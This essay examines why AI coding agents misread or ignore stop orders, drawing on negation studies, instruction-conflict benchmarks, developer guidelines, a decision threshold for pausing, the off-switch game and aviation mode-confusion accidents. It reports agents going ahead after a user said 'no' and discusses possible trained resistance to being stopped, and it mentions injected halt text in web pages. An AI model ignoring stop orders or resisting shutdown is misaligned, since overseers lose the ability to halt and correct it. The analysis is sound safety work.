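Nobody in the discussion compared the two styles under controlled conditions, and the problem may have come from a change in the model instead. The model's apologies don't help settle this, because a model can give a plausible reason for its behavior even if it isn't the real cause.

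Developers can't solve the problem by training models to obey every command they receive, because an agent would then also obey a command on a web page to delete a folder. Training it to distrust such commands protects against this but makes a legitimate hook with similar wording less effective.

### How well models handle "not"

Many orders to stop contain a negative, as in "don't push" or Yue's "Do not do that". Models make more mistakes with negatives than their fluency suggests.

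Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions in plain and negated forms. The models gave the same answer to both forms in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" People rarely ask such questions, so the failure rate for an ordinary instruction like "don't edit this file" could be much lower.

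The researchers also found that when models process the negated question, some components suppress the original answer and others promote a favored alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". To reduce the errors, Yoon and colleagues trained models to move further from the original answer the more confident they had been in it. If actions work like answers, a coding agent may be least likely to follow "don't implement it" when it would otherwise have been most likely to implement next.

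*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models have both working mechanisms for negation and shortcuts, learned early in training, that produce wrong answers. A model can therefore fail a test even though part of it has represented "not" correctly. The study covers only explicit words such as "not", so it leaves out orders like "hold off" or "leave it".

Understanding a prohibition and complying with it are also separate abilities. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested whether models can comply with negative instructions and found that they partly suppressed the forbidden output. Its authors take this as evidence that the models had understood the instructions.

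Models find two negatives harder to follow than one. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun found that open-source models making ethical decisions endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Those figures don't cover the leading closed models, but they are a reason to keep hook messages simple. "Do not stop while tests are not passing" contains two negatives and the word "stop". "Run the tests and finish when they pass" gives the same instruction without negatives or the word "stop".

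"Not" can have more than one valid reading. If a release checklist has no entry for security approval, "not approved" could mean that someone refused approval or that nobody has recorded a decision. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles whose correct answer depends on the meaning of "not". When the prompt didn't specify the meaning, the two frontier models in the study defaulted to the same reading. So if a developer uses one model to check how another interpreted an order, both could agree on a reading that the sender didn't intend.

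### Instructions that conflict or change

An order to stop usually conflicts with an earlier order to do the task. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two incompatible formatting rules, and gave one priority by placing it in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The models did not reliably follow the instruction with priority, and often favored one kind of rule regardless of which had priority. These models are now old, but bretonium's case involved the same kind of conflict, between a notice from the harness and the user's answer.

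In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that change partway through a task. They rewrote 165 web tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop or changing a project on a code-hosting site, so that the agent started each one with an incomplete or incorrect request. After the agent had completed about 60% of the steps it would otherwise have taken, a message from the user changed the request by adding a requirement, correcting a mistake or withdrawing a detail.

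The researchers judged success by the final request. For comparison, they also ran each task without the message. The results for added requirements were:

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with the message | Average extra output per task, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 1,699 |
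| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 38 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 36 | 89 |

All six models used the new information, but even the best completed only 55% of the tasks. Some of the tasks are difficult even without an interruption, so the interruption doesn't account for every failure. Most agents that succeeded adapted quickly, and success rates leveled off about ten actions after the message.

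Agents that never received the message almost always failed if it corrected a mistake. They succeeded much more often if it withdrew a detail, because the original request often led to the right result anyway. In those cases, the message mainly helped agents finish sooner.

The study provides only indirect evidence about orders to stop, because none of its messages told the agent to stop. An agent may overlook a withdrawn detail and still produce an acceptable result, but overlooking an order to stop is a complete failure. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

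### Misunderstanding or resistance

Results of tests with shutdown and halt instructions have varied with how the instructions were worded and framed. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) also reports this effect for notices asking agents to withdraw.

One possible explanation for an agent's failure to stop is that its instructions are ambiguous. It has been told both to finish and to stop, nothing establishes which instruction takes priority, and it guesses wrong. If this is right, most failures should disappear once the stop order specifies what must stop and that the order overrides the task.

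The other possible explanation is that models resist being stopped. Developers train agents by rewarding completed tasks, which could teach a model to treat an order to stop as an obstacle. If so, models would still fail to stop when the order is clear, and would fail more often when they have more to lose by stopping, such as when a task is nearly finished.

If a model's compliance depends on how the order is worded, ambiguity is a better explanation than resistance. But this doesn't rule out resistance, because a reworded order can be more forceful as well as clearer. A better test would start by asking the model, outside the task, what the order means. If it answers correctly but doesn't comply during the task, misunderstanding is a weaker explanation. Even then, the order might have been harder to notice among thousands of lines of tool output.

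Ambiguity and resistance are equally bad for someone watching an agent delete the wrong files, but they need different fixes. A developer can resolve ambiguity by rewriting the stop message, while resistance calls for different training or a halt that the harness enforces.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. On clear orders to stop, the three discussed here largely agree.

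In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine its overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down. If a request to pause or to stop an action really comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply, though it can say that it disagrees.

Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, and scrutinize requests to unlock behavior more than requests to be more cautious. An unverified message saying "stop" therefore needs less proof than one saying "go ahead". Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing other work. But Claude should take particular care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

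OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source and gives text in tool outputs no authority by default. It prohibits models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. It requires autonomous work to have an agreed scope, including a condition at which the agent must stop unless someone renews the scope. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the drawbacks of asking against those of making a wrong assumption.

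Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

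These rules alone would not have settled bretonium's case. A model that fully accepts human control can still go wrong if it interprets "no" as "stop asking and do it". It also needs a way to act when it isn't sure what a person meant.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose an agent receives a signal that might be an order to halt, and let p be the probability that the sender meant a halt. Pausing when the sender didn't mean a halt causes a loss of Cs, and continuing when the sender did causes a loss of Cc. Assume for now that the right choice causes no loss.

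The expected cost of pausing is (1 − p) × Cs, and the expected cost of continuing is p × Cc. Pausing is better when

(1 − p) × Cs < p × Cc,

which rearranges to

p > Cs / (Cs + Cc).

If wrongly continuing and needlessly pausing are equally bad, the agent should pause when it is more likely than not that someone wanted it to halt. If wrongly continuing is fifty times as bad, the agent should pause when that probability is above 1/51, or about 2%, which means pausing even if it is 95% sure that nobody wanted it to.

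In bretonium's case, a needless pause might have taken ten seconds, enough time to type "yes, go ahead". Undoing unwanted code might have taken five minutes. The threshold for pausing is then 10/310, or about 3%. If the model was 70% confident that "no" meant "stop asking", there was still a 30% chance that it had its normal meaning. That is about ten times the threshold, so the agent should have waited or asked.

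The agent has to estimate p itself, and its estimate may be biased if training has rewarded it for finishing. A low threshold leaves some room for error. If p is really 30% and the threshold is 3%, the agent could underestimate p by a factor of nine and still pause.

The threshold also depends on whether anyone is available. If the same exchange happened at the start of an unattended eight-hour run, a needless pause could waste all eight hours. If undoing the work would still take five minutes, the threshold rises to about 99%. Under the rule, the agent should then continue with work that is easy to reverse unless it is almost certain that a halt was meant. For an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, Cc is much higher and the threshold falls again.

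Under these assumptions, the threshold never reaches 100%, so an agent that is certain someone ordered a halt should always pause. Developers still have good reason to make compliance with clear orders a firm rule, because an agent that repeats this calculation for every order can justify ignoring one by exaggerating the harm of stopping.

An agent can also be too cautious. If it pauses at every message containing the word "wait", people may turn off the pausing or say yes to its questions without reading them. An attacker could also stop the agent by hiding the word "halt" in a web page. The agent should therefore assign a low p to text from a source with no authority over the task.

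### Stopping halfway through a migration

The rule depends on a pause doing no harm if the sender wanted a halt, but stopping abruptly can cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database table in batches, and the shop's website can't take orders while a batch is incomplete. Halfway through a batch, the programmer sends the agent an unclear message, "hold on".

Let D be the damage from an abrupt stop, which occurs whatever the programmer meant. Stopping immediately is then better than continuing only if

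p > (Cs + D) / (Cs + Cc).

Suppose a needless pause costs $10, wrongly continuing to the end costs $500, and an abrupt stop does $300 of damage. Stopping immediately is then better than continuing only if the probability that the order meant stop is above 310/510, or about 61%, compared with 2% if stopping did no damage. If an abrupt stop does $500 of damage or more, stopping immediately is never better than continuing.

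As a third option, the agent can finish the current batch and then pause. If the programmer did want a halt, this short delay might cost $20. The table gives the expected cost of each option at two values of p.

| What the agent does | 10% chance that a halt was meant | 90% chance that a halt was meant |
|---|---|---|
| Stops immediately | $309 | $301 |
| Finishes the batch, then pauses | $11 | $19 |
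| Continues to the end | $50 | $450 |

Finishing the batch is the best option in both columns, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p. It only needs to identify the next safe stopping point.

The answer changes if the migration is doing the damage. Suppose the programmer has noticed that the agent is overwriting addresses with blanks, and finishing the batch would cost $400 instead of $20. At a 90% chance that a halt was meant, finishing the batch has an expected cost of $361, so stopping immediately is better. The agent can learn this from an order such as "stop now, the data is wrong", but not from "hold on".

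Many databases automatically undo an incomplete transaction, so an abrupt stop does much less harm. An agent can also plan for interruptions by working in small batches and recording its progress. If it hasn't identified a safe stopping point before it starts, it may have to look for one after someone tells it to stop.

### A hook that means "continue"

Suppose a stop hook blocks the end of a turn with the reason "Two tests in auth.test.ts still fail". An agent that responds to words such as "stop" and "block" might treat this as a possible order to halt. With a 2% threshold, even a small suspicion would make it pause.

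The documented meaning of the signal should keep p, the chance that the hook's author meant a halt, far below that. The author attached the script to an event where a block sends the agent back to work, and the reason given for the block names work that remains. If p is one in a thousand, the agent should continue even if wrongly continuing would be fifty times as bad as a needless pause. It should stop only if wrongly continuing would be about a thousand times as bad.

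The message can also contradict the event. In the earlier example of an emergency script attached to the wrong event, the agent receives "Halted by operator" as its reason to continue. Somebody has clearly tried to stop the agent, because a script's author can easily choose the wrong event but is much less likely to write "Halted by operator" by accident. Here p is high, and the agent should stop acting.

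Although the hook blocks every attempt to end the turn, the agent can still stop making tool calls and reply only with text, saying that it is treating the message as an order to stop. Claude Code then ends the turn when it reaches its limit on consecutive continuations.

### The off-switch game

The cost threshold gives an agent a rule for when to pause, but no reason to let a person make the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a mathematical model of a robot and a human who can switch it off.

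The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Switching off has a value of zero. In the basic version, the human knows the action's value, allows the action if that value is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off.

If U is the value of the action, acting immediately is worth the expected value E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops every harmful action and allows every useful one. Waiting is therefore worth at least as much as either alternative.

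Suppose a robot's action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring to the human is worth 8 on average, because the human stops the action if it would be harmful. The robot gains 4 by deferring, even though its action would probably have been useful.

How much the robot gains by waiting depends on how uncertain it is about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is also worth 10, so it gains nothing. The robot's incentive to wait also weakened when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed the human to make mistakes, because the human might switch it off when the action was useful.

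The game also assumes that the robot correctly reads what the human decides, which is the assumption that fails with an inverted veto. Let e be the probability that the robot reads the human's decision the wrong way around. In the example, the useful action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and the harmful one with probability e. The value of waiting becomes

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

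| Chance of misreading the signal | Value of waiting | Value of acting immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | −4 | 4 |

Occasional misreadings reduce the benefit of deferring but don't remove it. If the robot misreads more than a third of the decisions, it would do better on average by acting without asking. If it misreads every one, it skips all the useful actions and carries out only the harmful ones.

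An agent should not disregard its overseers because their signals are unreliable when it can check what they meant. In the example, one clarifying question that cuts misreadings from 50% to 10% raises the value of waiting from 2 to 6.8, far more than a brief delay would lower it. The game also gives both sides the same goal, whereas a real agent might have learned a different one. In that case, the overseer most needs to be able to overrule the agent's own estimate of the value of acting.

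### Four questions for the agent

The evidence suggests an order in which an agent can work through an unclear signal. Each answer narrows what the next has to settle.

1. Who sent it? A person in charge of the task can halt it, and so can a script that such a person installed. A sentence in a web page has no such authority. In bretonium's session, the "no" came from the user and the notice about the mode came from the harness, so only the "no" answered the agent's question. If the agent can't identify the sender, it should require less proof for "stop" than for "continue".

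2. Which event does it answer? A "no" after "Shall I implement it?" refuses the implementation. A denied tool call refuses that call, and a block from a stop hook sends the agent back to work. If the text contradicts the event, as "Halted by operator" does in a stop hook, the agent should give more weight to the text when it clearly describes a halt.

3. What state is safe to stop in? Before a new action, the agent can usually just not start it. Partway through an action, it should compare the nearest safe stopping point with the harm that continuing might do before it gets there. In the migration, that means finishing the batch, unless there is reason to think the batch itself is doing the damage.

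4. Can it ask? If a person is available, the agent should pause in the safe state and ask a question that fits the uncertainty, such as "Do you want me to cancel the migration, or only wait?" A bare "Shall I continue?" invites another one-word answer that the agent could misread. If nobody can answer, the agent should apply the threshold, favor steps that it can reverse, and record what it has completed and why it stopped or continued.

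## What research on mode confusion found

In the early 1980s, psychologists described a mistake people can make when one input has different effects in different states of a machine, as a veto does in an agent harness. They first studied it in people using word processors and other simple devices. Researchers later studied it in airline cockpits, a harder case because an autopilot can change its own state in flight.

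### Mode errors, mode confusion and automation surprises

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to an input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that operates a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but the sound continues because the remote doesn't send commands to the television until someone presses "TV". The buttons look the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

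Pressing "mute" here is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in his 1981 classification of slips, actions that don't go as intended. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, point out that a mode error combines a person who has lost track of the mode with a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes.

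The early devices changed modes only when somebody operated them. An autopilot can also change modes when the plane reaches a target altitude, or when a pilot's settings would make the flight unsafe. Sarter and Woods extended the idea of mode error to such machines in the NASA report and in a 1995 journal article. A mode error on a word processor did harm only if the person typed something, but a pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot has changed modes can cause harm by doing nothing.

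Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind such errors. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a definition that includes both thinking the automation is in a different mode from its actual one and not fully understanding what it does in certain modes.

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually noticed the problem from the plane's behavior rather than from the displays. For example, they might see the plane fly past its intended altitude, which can leave little time to recover. Pilots' questions about such incidents included "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

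According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user has an incomplete understanding of how it works in different situations.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three terms apply to the emergency script described earlier, which exits with code 2 whenever a file named HALT exists. Attaching it to the Stop event was a mode error, because the same exit code would have been correct if the script had run before a tool call. The team's belief that the code always means "stop" was mode confusion, and the automation surprise came when the agent kept running.

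### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly the plane along a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these figures could be too high for the airline as a whole.

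The pilots also gave 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded, and six of being unable to leave the approach mode, which guides the plane down to the runway. In one of those six cases, a controller suddenly told the crew to hold their altitude and turn left. The pilots tried to select the altitude-hold and heading modes, but neither would engage. They finally switched off all the automation.

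In a later experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were about to finish their training on it. The simulator had the cockpit's instruments and displays but didn't reproduce the plane's motion, because it was designed for teaching the flight management system.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically. Below 64 knots, it drives the throttle levers toward takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them, so the same pull keeps the power reduced.

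Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the 16 realized they had left it out. Two others weren't sure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, "just in case". The other four pilots had disconnected the autothrottle immediately, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know why it mattered.

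The pilots answered a question and didn't have to abort a real takeoff, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have failed. A pilot who felt the levers moving forward might have disconnected the autothrottle in time. But Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't understand the automation would be ready to intervene.

A `/goal` remains set after Claude Code's limit on continuations ends the turn, so the programmer has to remove it separately, just as a pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle.

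The researchers also asked the 20 pilots how to leave the approach mode once the plane had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't. Six pilots thought they could leave the mode by pressing the approach button again.

At another point, the researchers simulated the loss of the glide slope, the radio signal that guides a plane down at the right angle. When its indicator disappeared from the display, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods didn't measure these times precisely, but they concluded that removing an indicator may be a poor way to alert pilots to a fault. A hook that the harness has skipped is also hard to notice, because it produces no output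 and the agent carries on normally.

Some pilots were surprised by gaps in their knowledge. One told the researchers afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar modes, so they may not discover what they don't understand until an unusual situation arises.

### Mode changes that pilots missed or couldn't explain

Pilots can miss a mode change even when the display shows it. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered changes in the mode controlling the plane's vertical path. The display showed every change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots failed to detect 30–40% of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode.

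Ordinary actions can also change a mode by accident. In February 2007, the first officer of a DC-9 switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb while cleaning its control panel with a wet wipe. The crew didn't notice the slow climb until an altitude alert sounded.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested whether airline pilots could explain why properly working automation did something unexpected. They described five such events and analyzed questionnaires from 178 pilots, each of whom explained three of the events.

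In one event, a plane is climbing to an altitude that the pilot has selected. Just as the automation begins to level off, a controller assigns a lower altitude, and the pilot enters it. The plane keeps climbing instead of leveling off, because the automation has already entered a mode for capturing the first altitude, in which it doesn't respond to new entries.

Of the 89 pilots who received this event, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave none. Results for the other events varied widely. When the plane overshot its turn toward the runway, a mistake a human pilot could also make, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. When the plane missed its altitude limits during a programmed descent, only 21% did.

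Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training on automation predicted how well the pilot did. However, the pilots were explaining events on paper, and some events may not have applied to the planes they flew. Mauro and colleagues concluded that training should cover how the automation gets its information, what it is controlling, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target.

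### Drawing a machine as states and transitions

Andre and Degani looked for mode problems in the machine's design. They drew the machine as a set of states connected by arrows and labeled each arrow with the input or condition that triggers the change. If the same input leads to two different outcomes and the controls look identical in both cases, the user can't tell which outcome to expect.

They tried the method on a car's cruise control after it surprised Degani on a rainy night. He had switched it on in slow traffic at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. At his exit, he took his foot off the pedal to slow down on the ramp. When the speed fell to just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged toward the intersection. He lost control of the car, but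 there were no others nearby.

Andre and Degani divided the system into five levels. The last column applies their diagram to the moment on the ramp.

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | If the driver takes their foot off the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | The driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | The driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored, after the driver has braked | The driver | The car keeps slowing |
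| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is pressing the gas to go faster | The driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| 5 | Engaged and holding the set speed | The cruise control | The driver's foot is already off the gas |

Degani was at level 4 but expected the car to behave as it would at level 2. The switches were in the same position at both levels, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember setting the speed. Andre and Degani argue that a machine shouldn't depend on the driver's memory, because its display should show everything needed to predict what it will do next.

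The levels are nested, so turning the cruise control off returns the driver to level 1 from any other level. A driver can safely use an off switch that works this way without knowing the current state. Braking does less, because the car keeps the stored speed and pressing "resume" engages the cruise control again.

The same method can be used on the Escape key in Claude Code, from the behavior that Anthropic documents:

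| State when the programmer presses Escape | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The agent is working and no messages are queued | The agent becomes idle |
| The agent is working and messages are queued | The agent starts on the queued messages |
| A tool server's question is on the screen | The question closes and the agent continues |
| A self-paced loop is waiting for its next round | The harness cancels the wake-up and the loop ends |

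The first two rows differ only in whether a message is waiting. A programmer who has forgotten a queued message is in the same position as Degani on the ramp. Escape is more like the brake than the off switch, because it stops the current work but leaves some instructions in place.

A person can't check every arrow in a large system's diagram by eye. Rosenkrans describes how researchers from NASA and Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, used software to search a model of an autopilot for ignored inputs and hidden modes. This method also suits agent harnesses.

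### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructed the flight from the cockpit voice and flight data recorders. The plane crashed 100 seconds after the first mistake.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever. This lever selects go-around mode, in which the plane abandons the landing and climbs away. It sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move it in the same direction they move the thrust lever to reduce thrust. Engine power increased and the plane leveled off above its proper path.

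The captain noticed and told the first officer to "disengage it". The commission thought "it" more likely meant go-around mode than the automatic throttle. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission couldn't determine which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted the automation to return the plane to its landing path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

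The first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to lower the nose. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilots responded by tilting the much larger horizontal stabilizer, to which the elevators are attached, in the nose-up direction. After about 18 seconds, the stabilizer had almost reached its limit.

In most modes, a push on the wheel with a force of 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode on this plane, it didn't. The harder the pilots tried to push the nose down, the more the autopilots moved the stabilizer the other way. Several other inputs also failed to do what the crew probably expected:

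| What the crew did | What they could reasonably expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the wheel forward | The autopilots would disconnect, or the nose would go down | The autopilots stayed on and moved the stabilizer nose-up |
| Pressed the trim switch | The stabilizer would move | It didn't respond, because the autopilots were on |
| Probably selected landing mode | Landing mode would replace go-around mode | Go-around mode stayed on, because leaving it required other selections first |
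| Disconnected the autopilots | The first officer would regain normal control | The stabilizer stayed near its nose-up limit |

After disconnecting the autopilots, the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The plane's stall protection then increased engine power automatically, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the plane climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled.

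Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from doing anything more but didn't undo what they had already done, and neither pilot seems to have realized where the stabilizer was. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a migration also leaves its earlier changes in place, so the person who takes over needs to know what state the system is in.

During the A300-600's development, a sound called the "whooler" warned pilots whenever the stabilizer was moving, including under autopilot. British regulators wanted Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound for all flight under autopilot. The commission thought that hearing the sound continuously would have alerted the crew to the problem.

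In June 1993, after similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, Airbus recommended a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the wheel. Because the modification was only recommended, China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, and none did before the crash. The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented this situation.

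The change in meaning was one of several causes. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 contributing factors, including poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's delay in taking over and unclear manuals. The manual described overriding the autopilot as a protection against abnormal behavior, but included a caution against doing so in go-around mode.

### A stall warning that stopped too soon

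A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose. At Nagoya, the stall warning sounded for two seconds and then stopped, although the commission believed the plane remained stalled until it hit the ground. The speed had dropped below 75 knots, and the computer apparently classified its angle measurement as invalid. The warning returned about 13 seconds later, after the nose had dropped and the plane was descending.

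The same kind of logic had worse consequences for the pilots of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The plane then climbed and stalled. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the measurements of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the angle measurements again, and the warning came back.

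The warning therefore sounded when the pilots began to do the right thing and stopped when they went back to doing the wrong one. Nobody can know how much this influenced them, since they were also dealing with unreliable speed readings at night. But the warning was silent both when the plane was flying normally and when the stall was too severe for the computers to measure.

A harness can produce the same ambiguity. A hook script that prints nothing may have found no problem, or it may have crashed before checking. In products that fail open, the agent continues in both cases.

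### Stop buttons in keyless cars

Many keyless cars have one button for starting and stopping the engine. A short press turns the engine off when the car is parked, but many models ignore a short press when the car is moving, and the driver has to hold the button down instead. On Toyota models from the late 2000s, the driver had to hold it for about three seconds.

The delay is sensible because it keeps a passenger who bumps the button on a highway from shutting off the engine. But a driver normally uses the button only when parked, so every trip reinforces the habit of pressing it briefly. If the car starts accelerating out of control, the driver will probably jab at the button, and repeated short presses may do nothing. Three seconds is also a long time to hold a button in an emergency, when the driver has no reason to think that holding it longer would help.

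Here the car ignores an input that always worked before. This differs from Nagoya because the car doesn't do the opposite of what the driver wants. Codex ignores `"continue": false` before a tool call in much the same way.

### Testing ways to prevent mode errors

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tested whether sensory feedback could reduce mode errors in a text editor. Some people saw a change on the screen showing their current mode. Others held down a foot pedal to stay in one of the modes. Both kinds of feedback helped, but the pedal reduced errors more. People can't easily forget a mode while they are holding it in place with a foot, even if they look away from the screen.

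The pedal works well for a mode that lasts a few seconds. It is less practical for an agent that runs overnight, and it wouldn't help with mode changes that the machine makes by itself. Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch to announce such changes, since pilots' eyes are already busy. But people may remove an alert that sounds too often during normal operation, as the "whooler" illustrates.

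Another proposal was to have the machine reject inputs that don't make sense in the current mode. Sarter and Woods warned that this works only if there is just one correct action for each intention, or if the machine can infer what the person wants. Otherwise it has to question almost every action and will interrupt people at bad times. They also considered requiring every team member, human or machine, to agree to an input before it takes effect, but thought this could add more work than the automation saved.

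The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design with seven, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. The design also replaced some technical mode names with descriptions of what the plane would do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". It was a proposal, so it lacks the experimental support the foot pedal has.

Pilots often fall back on switching the automation off. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." This works if the pilot can fly by hand and the automation has left the plane controllable, which it hadn't at Nagoya.

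### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agent harnesses have the main features that cause mode confusion in cockpits. The effects of exit code 2 and Escape depend on the agent's state, which can change without any action by the overseer, such as when the harness condenses the conversation.

The display can also mislead the operator. In the earlier FileChanged example, it would show confirmation of a halt that never happened. This is worse than the cruise control in Degani's car, which gave no indication.

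Timing makes these problems more serious. Woods and Sarter found that automation tends to need the most attention when people are busiest. People also need a stop signal most in an emergency, when they have the least time to work out which state the machine is in. Summer Yue, for example, sent three orders to stop, but none of them used a phrase that the harness recognized.

A pilot has to respond within seconds, but programmers write a hook's answers in advance, so they can read the documentation, try the script on a harmless task and ask a colleague to check it. This should prevent many of the mistakes that pilots make under pressure. But a mistake in a hook repeats every time the script runs, and the person watching the agent may never have read the script.

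The pilots in these studies were professionals trained on a particular aircraft, whereas anyone can install a coding agent and start using it the same day, and its controls may change with the next update. These differences could make mode errors more common among people who supervise agents, but the freedom to pause and look something up could make them less common. We can't tell from the pilot studies which effect is larger, so a figure such as 16 out of 20 isn't a reliable estimate for programmers.

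The largest difference between an autopilot and an AI agent is that the agent interprets words. The autopilots at Nagoya responded to force on the control wheel only as programmed, and couldn't infer from the captain's remarks that the crew wanted to land. A model can correct an overseer's mode error, for example by treating "Halted by operator" as an order to stop even when it comes from a stop hook. It can also misread a clear signal, as one did with bretonium's "no".

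## Designing and testing a stop signal with one meaning

An agent harness is software, so its maker can fix a confusing control with an update. China Airlines, by contrast, was waiting to modify its flight computers until they needed repair. Several changes would make the effects of stop signals easier to predict, though each has a drawback.

### Names that state the outcome

The simplest change is to name each answer after what happens next. In Claude Code, the names could look like this:

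| Present answer | Where the overseer gives it | Name by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "deny" | Before a tool call | `skip_action` |
| "block" | At a stop | `keep_working` |
| No decision | At a stop | `end_turn` |
| `"continue": false` | At any event that supports it | `end_run` |

The team that attached its HALT script to the Stop event would have had to write `keep_working` in a script meant to halt the agent in an emergency, and somebody would probably have noticed the mistake.

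Event names can mislead too. Anthropic uses `StopFailure` for the event that occurs when an API error ends a turn. Someone who sees that name in a log could easily think the agent failed to stop, when it stopped because of an error. `TurnEndedByError` would be clearer.

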